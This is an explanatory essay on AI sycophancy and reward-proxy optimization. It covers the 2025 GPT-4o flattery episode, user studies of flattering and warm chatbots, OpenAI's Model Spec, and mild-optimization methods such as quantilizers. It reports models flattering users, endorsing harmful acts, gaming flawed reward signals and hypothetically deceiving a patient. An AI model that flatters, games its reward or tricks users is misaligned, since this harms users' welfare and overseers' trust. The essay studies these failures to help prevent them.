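On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

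The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. Each reply's training score is a weighted average of its two scores.

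| Weight on thumbs ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If the weight starts at 10 percent and three separate changes each add 10 percentage points, the training still favours the frank reply after any one or two of the changes, but favours the flattering reply after all three.

OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release tracked sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The company released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to block future releases with this kind of problem, even when the ratings are good.

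So OpenAI withdrew the model within days even though it had received good ratings. But the company did not publish any measurement of how the update affected anyone's welfare, and its explanation of the cause is its own early assessment.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologize

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattery affects people. They first measured how common it was in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged that the poster was in the wrong, but the models still endorsed what the poster had done in 51 percent of cases. They also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful or dishonest actions,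 such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document. Newer models have since overtaken several of these, so the rates may be different now.

In three experiments, US participants received replies that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour in a conflict. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat. The table compares participants who got endorsing replies with those who got critical ones.

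| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

A friendly tone made no significant difference to these effects. Telling people that the adviser was an AI did not reduce them either, although people trusted it less than an adviser described as human. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement. This may be partly because the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

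Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again. Many called it objective or fair. Yet the same replies made people surer of themselves and less willing to repair a relationship, which is direct evidence against using ratings as a proxy for what benefits users. Training on such ratings would produce more of these replies.

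It is less clear that the users themselves were worse off. An apology benefits the other person first, and the experiments didn't measure anyone's well-being. The "dependence" in the title means users' intention, after one session, to use the model again. In the live chats, nobody established who had been in the right, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Criticism could therefore have caused part of the difference by making people more contrite.

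### Liking an assistant less and missing it more

Ratings from a single conversation could also mislead a developer because people's reactions change over time. To find out how, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran a four-week randomized trial with 2,028 UK adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Participants talked for five to ten minutes every weekday to a version of Llama-3.1-70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones of the time.

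The researchers made five versions of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity or subtracting it, at strengths from −1 to +1. The +1 version was warm and chatty and claimed feelings and experiences of its own, while the −1 version was cold and formal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, with a model that either could or couldn't remember earlier chats.

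In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. They didn't find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful at any point in the study.

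Attachment, by contrast, grew. Over the month, people reported feeling sadder when their conversations ended. The increase was steeper with the warm versions, though much of it came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People who had talked to warm versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Across all participants, the sense that the model understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one puts one more person in this group. If those people also discuss personal matters with the AI, one more person joins the group for every 11.

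People liked the warm versions less than the ratings predicted, but the warm versions were still ahead at the end. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a strength of about +0.5, below the warmest setting, so a developer that optimized for ratings would end up with roughly the assistant that people get most attached to, not an absurdly clingy one. Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 at 0.28 and found that models had been getting warmer each year.

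The trial showed no mental health benefit from warm versions. They put people in a slightly better mood right after a chat, but this effect faded over the weeks. After a month, the difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way, and there was no clear difference in loneliness and social connection. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms for Goodhart's law, this looks like a case where optimizing a measure is useless rather than harmful.

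One result points to a small loss. People who talked about personal matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who talked about politics. Compared with participants in a separate study who had chatted only once, the people who talked about personal matters were no worse off, and those who talked about politics were somewhat better off. This suggests that the personal conversations took the place of something more beneficial, though the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random.

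### Advice that people follow

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of whether ordinary advice from an assistant makes people's lives better, which neither of the previous two studies tested. The trial included 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. The researchers also varied whether GPT-4o was told to follow safe professional practice, whether it was told to give concrete suggestions, and whether it had personal information about the participant.

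Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5 percent of the control group, who had discussed hobbies, because GPT-4o gives advice even about those. People followed more than 60 percent of the highest-stakes advice, so bad advice could do real damage. This trial produced little bad advice. A filter removed potentially harmful messages before participants saw them, and without it 22 people would have received at least one.

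The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to their starting scores. This isn't surprising, since they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about their problems. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had followed the advice were doing better than people who hadn't, but this was equally true of those given advice about hobbies, so motivated people may simply be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

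Giving GPT-4o personal information slightly increased advice-following (from 73.6 to 77.7 percent) and well-being at the follow-up (by 0.05), but well-being was still no higher than in the control group.

Luettgau and colleagues didn't compare a more pleasing GPT-4o with a less pleasing one, so this trial doesn't test the effect of training on a proxy. The lack of benefit may have nothing to do with how OpenAI trained the model. A single talk with a good friend might not have raised anyone's well-being three weeks later either. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether doing so was better than doing nothing. Some good advice, such as a suggestion to retrain for another career, also takes longer to help.

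The trial does undermine the inference that people benefit from an assistant's advice because they act on it. These users acted on the advice and, on average, were no better off than people who had chatted about their hobbies. A developer who saw only that three-quarters of users acted on the advice might reasonably conclude that the assistant was improving their lives.

### A mode for the user's long-term good

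Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one widely available mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would have to opt in. Immediate preference would remain a reasonable target for coding, summaries and other work that people can judge on the spot.

In this mode, users would also choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the request through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. Suppose Ben asks the assistant to cancel his next therapy session. As a concierge, it would cancel. As a collaborator, it might go through his reasons with him. As a coach, it would remind him that he wanted to be walking by spring and ask what had changed. If he still wanted to cancel, it would do so, because the user can always overrule it. It would have to explain any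 disagreement briefly, citing his own goals or the evidence.

To find out whether the mode works, developers would ask willing users days or weeks later whether they regretted a decision, saw their situation more clearly or had made progress towards a goal. Anderson and colleagues also suggest existing questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. For training, they describe three kinds of signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

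1. Score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's view.
2. Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out.
3. Compare whole conversations by their results, and favour those that leave people with less regret.

They give the example of a user who keeps asking about ambiguous signals from someone they are attracted to. Each time, the assistant replies that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is wrong, and a rater would approve of each one. But after several weeks, the user has put off facing the obvious conclusion that the other person isn't interested. Only a measure covering the whole period can count this delay against the assistant.

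Anderson and colleagues tell people who think training on preferences is the right default that it can remain the default. To the objection that long-term outcomes are private and hard to measure, they reply that follow-ups should be voluntary and minimal, and that developers already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits. To the objection that their approach is paternalistic, they reply that users choose the mode and have the right to overrule it, but they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

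The last objection is that better product design would be enough, without any change in training. They answer that a model trained for approval will keep working against the design. The GPT-4o episode supports the objection more than they allow. OpenAI removed much of the bad effect in one night by changing the model's instructions, before it replaced the model. The new instructions may not hold up over long conversations, but experiments could test this.

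They compare a good assistant to a parent who refuses a child sweets, and to a therapist who doesn't accept everything a client says. The therapist is the better comparison, because an adult who sees a therapist has asked for someone who will disagree. For the same reason, making the mode voluntary answers much of the case against paternalism. But it also limits how much good the mode can do, because people who mistake flattery for an objective opinion have no reason to switch to a coach. Many of the participants whom Cheng and colleagues exposed to flattery made this mistake.

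An assistant that aimed only at its user's well-being could also neglect everyone else. It might advise someone to stop visiting a tiresome father. Anderson and colleagues would therefore add constraints against harming other people.

### Avoiding harm and aiming at good

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that most work on making AI systems safe concerns what a system must not do, such as help build weapons, discriminate or deceive. A system that avoids all of these ends up in what they call a large "satisficing" region, where it is not unsafe but isn't reliably good for anyone either. They want developers to aim for human flourishing as well, including health, close relationships, meaning and character.

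This is an unusual use of "satisficing". Simon's house seller wants a good price and stops when an offer is high enough. The systems that Laukkonen and colleagues describe have a limit on harm but no target for benefit. Ana could follow the same policy by never hurting Ben, even if she never visited him. Laukkonen and colleagues are right that this falls short of care, but it doesn't follow that an assistant must do as much good as possible. Its developers could also set a threshold for benefit and train it to meet that threshold reliably.

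Laukkonen and colleagues are undecided about maximizing. Their abstract mentions "maximizing human flourishing", but later they warn against systems that treat well-being as a single objective to maximize, because people should direct their own lives. They propose letting users and communities decide which goals a system pursues. Some people might want an assistant that simply follows instructions, while others might choose one that holds them to their long-term aims. This is close to Anderson and colleagues' choice of roles. It lets the target differ from person to person but doesn't make any one person's target easier to measure.

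### Whether a longer-term measure solves the problem

Measuring satisfaction later corrects errors that come from measuring it too early. If people tire of a chatty assistant after two weeks, their ratings from the fourth week will reflect it. OpenAI planned this kind of correction after the GPT-4o episode. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

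But people can be satisfied for a long time with something that does them no good. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people came to want the assistant more even as they liked it less. A developer who measured success by whether users still wanted to talk to the assistant after a month would be rewarding attachment.

Anderson and colleagues propose asking users about results, which is better, but an assistant could learn to improve those answers too without helping anyone. For example, the people whom Cheng and colleagues exposed to flattery became surer that they had been right, and people who are sure of that have little to regret. Training an assistant to minimize regret could therefore bring back the flattery its developers wanted to remove. An assistant could also raise users' reported progress by talking them into easier goals. And users who have given up on the assistant may not answer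 the follow-up questions, which would inflate the average.

Developers can also learn little about individual replies from long-term results. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month of talking about personal matters instead of politics changed emotional health by 0.06 standard deviations. Spread evenly over 20 sessions, that is 0.003 per session. Each session contained several replies, so a developer could not tell from the result which reply was responsible.

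This is why Anderson and colleagues suggest scoring single replies or predicting outcomes early. But a model that predicts outcomes is also a proxy with errors, and hard optimization will exploit them, as it did with the reward models that Gao and colleagues tested. Anderson and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They recommend a technique that spreads a late reward over earlier replies without changing which behaviour is best, but note that it doesn't help anyone specify the right reward.

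Long-term follow-ups are also scarce. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, replacing a million comparisons of single replies with a thousand comparisons of long-term results would reduce the achievable gain by about 29 percent. That would be worthwhile if the long-term results were a much better measure of users' welfare, since a larger gain on the wrong measure wouldn't help them.

So a longer-term measure can still be over-optimized, but it is probably a better target, because regret after a month must be closer to welfare than a thumbs-up is, and a proxy with smaller errors can be optimized harder before it fails. None of the three experimental studies shows how much better it would be. Luettgau and colleagues varied GPT-4o's instructions, and Kirk and colleagues adjusted a finished model, so neither trial involved a model trained on long-term well-being. Anderson and colleagues describe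 such a model but haven't trained one.

Long-term measures may be safest as a check. Anderson and colleagues suggest that developers use follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only after validating them. Suppose a developer trains five versions in the usual way and asks users of each about regret three weeks later. Choosing the best of the five optimizes the regret score far less than training on it would. If a new version gets higher ratings but its users report no less regret, the developer has a reason to stop, which is roughly the warning OpenAI lacked in April 2025.

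### What developers say they want

Developers also set out in writing how an assistant should treat its users. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec's five main values are now faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care.

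Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines care as paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. None of this requires wanting things to go well for the user. The value of human agency is closer to promoting welfare, since it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

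In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passages of the spec that bear most directly on pleasing people. OpenAI criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that risks paternalism. Instead, the model should consider how a user might respond to better information or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, it can mention that they may regret it. But it may not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

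This resembles the position that Ana may argue with Ben but not trick him into the car. It also rules out the easiest kind of flattery. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users can explicitly ask for answers from a particular point of view, but the model should not assume they want this because it thinks they would like to hear such answers. The model may use what it knows about them in other ways. If someone comparing job offers once said they wanted predictable hours, it can take that into account, as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it.

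Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a constitution instead. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. OpenAI cut back passages on kindness and loving humanity, which it classed as guidance on style, though he thinks they were more than that. If care means wanting things to go well for someone, a description of character can at least include that motive, whereas rules can only describe how a caring person would behave. But a developer still has to train a model to have the character or follow the rules. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a method that Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes its own answers against written principles and the results become training data. The model's judgment of what fits the principles then serves as a proxy, and it could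 be wrong in ways that further training would reinforce.

A policy also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI still released the flattering version of GPT-4o because none of its tests checked for sycophancy. OpenAI has since tested how well its models comply with an earlier version of the Spec, and the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100. When OpenAI published the October revision, it said its models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

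Under the Spec, a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same person. Suppose Ben tells the assistant on Monday not to let him cancel his therapy, then asks on Thursday to cancel. The assistant should remind him of what he said, but if he still wants to cancel, it should obey. Mowshowitz objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making it a real nuisance to back out. This would not be paternalistic, since Ben would be choosing the restriction himself. He might ask for a rule that he can cancel only after waiting a day, which would stop him from cancelling on a bad morning and still leave the decision with him.

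## Algorithms that stop short of maximizing

A developer who can't find a better measure of welfare can still limit how hard an assistant pursues the one it has. Mild optimization means any design that makes a system pursue a goal without pushing it to the maximum. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of a system told to paint one car pink. Ideally, the system paints the car and stops, without covering galaxies in pink cars or doing anything else drastic to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

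### Accepting any plan above a threshold

The simplest idea is to cap the score, but this fails because the system can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it keeps trying to raise its chance of success. Suppose it scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Extra pink cars add nothing to the score, but a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still beats one with a 0.999 chance. Similarly, an assistant that got full marks once Ben had done his exercises might ring him every ten minutes to raise the probability that he does them from 99 to 99.9 percent.

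A threshold satisficer removes that pressure. The developer supplies a goal and a level, and the system may carry out any plan whose expected score reaches the level. If 0.95 is enough, a single reminder with a 0.96 chance of success will do. But ringing Ben all day also scores above 0.95, so the rule accepts that too. Simon's house seller could safely take the first satisfactory offer because offers for a house come from ordinary buyers. Similarly, every cabin on the hotel manager's list is ordinary. But when a system invents its own plans, the first one that reaches the level may not be ordinary.

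A satisficer might build a maximizer, because a maximizer would easily clear the threshold. Arbital points out that a satisficer could also end up maximizing without rewriting itself. At many steps in ordinary planning, taking the highest-ranked option is just as easy as taking any good one, and a satisficer has no reason to avoid it.

Some researchers apply thresholds only to secondary goals. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that chooses each piece of a reply to maximize one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping another, such as harmlessness, above a set level. In a preliminary test, harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged about 90 percent of the replies that scored above −12 to be harmless, so there was little to gain from pushing the score much higher. In GPT-4's comparisons of helpfulness, SITAlign beat an earlier method that combines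 several scores into a weighted sum by 22.3 percent. SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness, so it does not address errors in the helpfulness score.

Telling a model to stop when a result is good enough may not work either. *SimulCost* (2026) tested language models on choosing settings for physics simulations. In some runs, a model found an adequate result early but kept looking for the optimum, although its instructions said that every attempt added to the cost.

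### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different design, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Besides a proxy score, it needs a baseline distribution, which specifies how likely each possible action would be if someone trustworthy were acting. The baseline might describe what competent human helpers do. The quantilizer then follows three steps:

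1. Rank the baseline's actions by their proxy scores.
2. Keep the top fraction q of the baseline's probability and discard the rest.
3. Pick at random from what remains, in proportion to the baseline's probabilities.

With q = 0.1, the system picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of the things a human helper might have done. With q = 1, it imitates the human baseline. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to maximizing the score over all the actions in the baseline.

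This rule limits harm that the proxy doesn't count, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the key step. D(a) is the baseline's probability of taking action a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's, and h(a) is the action's uncounted harm, which is never negative.

- The actions that survive the cut had a total probability of q, and their probabilities must now add up to 1. Each one is therefore multiplied by 1/q. Discarded actions fall to zero, and an action that straddles the cut-off keeps only part of its probability. So for every action, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.
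- Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives: expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the baseline.

At q = 0.1, expected harm is at most 10 times what the trusted helpers would cause, and at q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If no action may become more than ten times as likely, making the best-scoring actions ten times as likely until the probabilities add up to 1 raises the average score most.

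The same limit makes a quantilizer much less likely than a threshold satisficer to build a maximizer. If the trusted helpers would build one in one case in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would build one in at most one case in 100,000.

### The three replies under a quantilizer

Gans's three replies can serve as a baseline. The best reply (true value 0.9) and the middling one (0.6) each make up 49 percent of it, and the misleading one (0.4), which has the highest proxy score, makes up the other 2 percent.

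With q = 0.5, the quantilizer keeps the misleading reply's whole 2 percent and fills the other 48 with the best reply. Doubling these gives probabilities of 4 and 96 percent, so the expected true value is 0.04 × 0.4 + 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.88. The same calculation for other values of q gives:

| q | Chance of the misleading reply | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
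| 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Best-of-n sampling never did better than 0.84. The quantilizer does better at q = 0.5 because it removes the middling reply and only doubles the chance of the misleading one.

The best setting is q = 0.51, where the middling reply has just disappeared. Below about 0.06, the user would be better off with an ordinary reply chosen at random. A developer can't work this out from the proxy, because the expected score rises all the way down the table. If the misleading reply were really the best of the three, with a true value of 0.95, every score and frequency would stay the same, but q = 0.02 would be the best of the four settings.

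To choose q, the developer therefore needs information from outside the score, such as what happened to users afterwards. An estimate of how often the baseline causes serious harm would also help. If trusted helpers cause serious harm in one case in 10,000 and the developer could accept one in 1,000, q can safely go as low as 0.1.

### Bad baselines and missing benefits

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on its baseline. If the baseline does serious harm 10 percent of the time, a limit of ten times that rate allows serious harm in every case. For an AI assistant, the most readily available baseline is a language model's ordinary replies. If half of those replies are flattering and the flattering ones score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose a flattering reply every time.

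*When to use quantilization* informally states the assumption behind the guarantee. The people who set the goal may forget to mention some possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Carers could easily violate this assumption. A family that does too much for Ben would supply a baseline full of over-helping and would probably not think to count it as a fault.

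A proxy can also miss benefits. Suppose half of the baseline's actions leave Ben to practise a task, with an uncounted benefit of 10, and the other half do it for him, with an uncounted harm of 10. The uncounted effects average zero. If doing the task for him scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps only those actions, and the average falls to −10. Expected harm only doubles, from 5 to 10, which the guarantee allows, but Ben loses the benefits of practice. Carey proved that if the proxy can miss both harms and benefits of any size, only imitating the baseline guarantees a minimum level of performance.

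Carey also tested quantilizers in three computer games, training them on recordings of people playing and giving them a deliberately flawed score. In one game, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to travel forward but earned points for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximize the points fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers outperformed the maximizers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only with the robot, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two games, imitation worked somewhat better.

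### Many choices in a row

When an assistant helps Ben every day, the limit on harm can loosen with each choice. Suppose that encouraging him to skip his exercises is harmless once but sets back his recovery if it happens ten days in a row. The baseline encourages skipping half the time, so a run of ten days would happen by chance about once in 1,000. If encouraging him to skip always gets the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does it every day, and the setback is certain. Each day's choice is only twice as likely as under the baseline, but doubling it on all ten days multiplies the risk of a setback by 1,024.

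This doesn't happen if each day's harm is separate, because the total then stays within twice the baseline's. For harms that build up, the developer could apply the quantilizer once to complete ten-day plans, which again limits the harm to twice the baseline's. But with only 20 possible replies a day, there are about 10 trillion such plans. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that the design depends heavily on the baseline.

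A developer can approximate a quantilizer for a single reply by drawing 100 replies from a model and picking one at random from the ten highest-scoring. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer is harder, and a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls it an open problem.

### Aiming for a range

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that more is better. The user specifies an acceptable range, called an aspiration, and the algorithm makes the expected total fall inside it. The algorithm also needs a model of each action's possible results and their probabilities.

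Suppose an assistant is planning Ben's walking practice and should get him to walk between 60 and 70 minutes a week on average. For each possible first choice, the algorithm calculates how much Ben would walk if every later choice minimized his walking, and how much if every later choice maximized it. These two totals are the ends of the range it can still achieve, and it doesn't have to follow either policy.

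| First action | Feasible weekly total in minutes |
|---|---:|
| Send one reminder | 0–40 |
| Book a group class | 50–90 |
| Book a daily trainer | 80–140 |

The algorithm can pick a candidate action by any criterion, such as disturbing Ben's routine as little as possible. If the candidate is the class, the range of 60–70 fits inside 50–90, so the assistant books it. If the candidate is the reminder, the range doesn't fit, and the algorithm shifts it down to the nearest one that does, 30–40. It then needs a second action to offset this from above, such as booking the trainer, for which the nearest range is 80–90. Sending the reminder with 40 percent probability and booking the trainer with 60 percent brings the average back to 60–70.

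After each action, the algorithm passes the aspiration on to the next step. Suppose the assistant books the class, and Ben is equally likely to have a good week, with a feasible total of 70–110, or a bad one, with 30–70. The midpoint of the original range, 65, lies three-eighths of the way along the class's interval of 50–90. The same position is 85 in a good week and 45 in a bad one, so the new ranges are 80–90 and 40–50, which average out to the original 60–70. Since each new range is feasible, the algorithm can repeat the procedure until the week ends and keep the expected total within the original range. If a range is too wide to fit within the feasible interval, the algorithm shrinks it.

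An aspiration can have the same form as a satisficer's threshold, such as "at least 60 minutes". Dima and colleagues point out that even then, the ranges passed to later steps may end below the highest feasible total, so the algorithm may rule out maximizing where satisficing would still allow it. A user can also set ranges for several measures at once, such as Ben's comfort and independence, without deciding how much of one to trade for the other.

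The guarantee covers only the average. Under the mixture of reminder and trainer, Ben walks either much less than he should or somewhat more, never an amount in the desired range. Dima and colleagues suggest using the freedom to choose candidate actions to reduce this variation, or to stay close to what people normally do. They advise against simply maximizing such safety criteria, because that could bring back the problems of maximizing. They recommend that the algorithm choose partly at random, so that it rarely picks an action that is special in a harmful way.

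The algorithm also assumes a world with finitely many situations, none of which recurs, and known probabilities for what follows each action, and nobody has such a model of Ben's week. Preliminary experiments suggest that a system could learn the quantities it needs when there is only one measure, but minutes of walking would still be a proxy. An assistant could hit 65 minutes exactly by making Ben walk on a sprained ankle. A moderate target would not prevent this, because it protects him from errors that occur mainly at extreme scores.

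### A score that falls after enough

A related proposal concerns systems trained by reinforcement learning. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that a score which merely rises more slowly at high levels still gives the system a reason to get as much as it can. They suggest a score that falls once the system has received enough:

utility = −|target − total reward|

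If the target is 65 minutes of walking, 60 and 70 minutes both score −5 and 130 minutes scores −65, so the assistant has no incentive to push Ben past the target. In the paper's example, an agent that gathers a shared resource would stop when it had what it needed and leave some for the others.

However, the system now maximizes closeness to the target. It might track every step Ben takes to avoid missing 65 by a minute, much as the system with the capped score kept acting to increase its certainty. The formula also penalizes a shortfall and an excess equally, though too little exercise may be worse for him than slightly too much.

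Designers also have to decide whether to apply the formula to each week's total or to the average. A coin toss between 0 and 130 minutes gets a perfect score if they apply it to the average, but −65 if they apply it to each week's total and then average the results. Vamplew and colleagues recommend the second method when the outcome of each episode matters, as it does for Ben.

They would also train the system for several targets at once, so that users could see what each one leads to before choosing. They haven't tested such a system.

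### Treating close scores as ties

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested another way to make a language model stop at good enough. The paper reports that reward models often give very different scores to equally good replies. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers when a model is asked to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner, because Djokovic won the men's singles and Farah won the men's doubles. One popular reward model scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3, slightly below a wrong answer. Training a system on such scores teaches it to favor some replies over others that are just as good.

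One method runs the reward model repeatedly, each time with random parts of it switched off, to see how much its scores vary. It then groups replies whose scores are too close to tell apart and gives every reply in a group the same score. A system optimizing for these scores therefore gains nothing by moving from one reply to another in the same group.

In a controlled test, Viswanathan and colleagues mixed a score for following instructions with an irrelevant score for style. Models trained on the raw mixture improved their style but got worse at following instructions, while models trained on grouped scores kept following them. In a more realistic test of instruction following and mathematical problem solving with popular reward models, grouping was never significantly worse than using the raw scores and was often much better.

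Grouping would also help with Gans's three replies. The best reply scores 0.62 and the misleading one 0.64. If the method treated these scores as tied and the system chose between the two replies in proportion to how often it normally gives each, it would give the best reply 96 percent of the time. The expected true value would be about 0.88 even after thousands of draws.

*From Curiosity to Caution* instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of replies the system is uncertain about. If the misleading reply lost 0.05 because it is rare and unfamiliar, the best reply would have the highest score, and a long search would bring the true value of the chosen reply close to 0.9.

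Both methods depend on some sign that the reward model's score is uncertain. A reward model trained on millions of ratings that favor flattery may score it consistently high, with no more variation than for any other reply, and flattery is also familiar. Researchers tested the methods on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and didn't measure whether anyone's life went better.

### Doubting the measure and owing only enough

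All of these designs accept less than the highest score, mainly because the highest score may not be the best result. This is a maximizer's reason for satisficing, like Pettit's defence of habits that do more good over a lifetime. It therefore does little to support the view that a carer may stop at good enough.

The two views have different implications if the measure improves. Suppose a developer uses q = 0.5 because of the misleading reply, then corrects the score so that this reply ranks last. The developer no longer has that reason to choose at random and should let the system pick the best reply. If users were owed only good-enough help, a more accurate score would not change how much the assistant had to do for them.

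Mild optimization can deprive users of a lot when the proxy is accurate, because the limit of 1/q applies to excellent actions as well as harmful ones. Suppose one reply in 1,000 would warn Ben that two of his medicines are dangerous together, and the score correctly ranks that reply first. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, which picks at random from the best tenth of replies, would warn him once in 100 cases. A system that drew 5,000 replies and kept the best would warn him more than 99 percent of the time.

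A developer could defend using the quantilizer in advance by saying that nobody knows whether the top-scoring replies are warnings or dangerous nonsense. That is a good defence if it is true. But if the developer knows that the score is reliable and that better replies place no extra burden on anyone, limiting the search would needlessly produce worse replies, as when Ana picks the worse of two equally convenient clinics.

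Mild optimization also doesn't ensure that people get as much as they are owed. A quantilizer chooses from the better part of its baseline, which may still be poor. If the baseline consists of what exhausted carers manage at the end of a shift, even the top tenth may not meet Ben's basic needs. A threshold satisficer has a minimum score, but the developer would need an ethical argument to set that score at the level of help Ben is owed.

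### Leaving room for the user's decision

None of these methods is enough by itself to make an assistant respect a person's choices. Suppose Ben refuses to go to therapy and the assistant could trick him into going. Making the assistant milder may make it less likely to trick him, but doesn't make it treat his refusal as a reason to rule out the trick.

How often a quantilizer tricks a reluctant patient depends on how often the helpers in its baseline would. If they would do so 1 percent of the time and the trick scores highly because it improves his recovery, then with q = 0.1 the assistant may trick him 10 percent of the time. With an aspiration-based algorithm, the user or developer can limit the probability of an undesired event. Dima and colleagues describe limits above zero, such as 1 percent. That makes sense for accidents, but Ben could reasonably object to a policy of deceiving him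 one time in 100. Under Vamplew and colleagues' formula, tricking him is acceptable as long as he ends up with the right amount of exercise.

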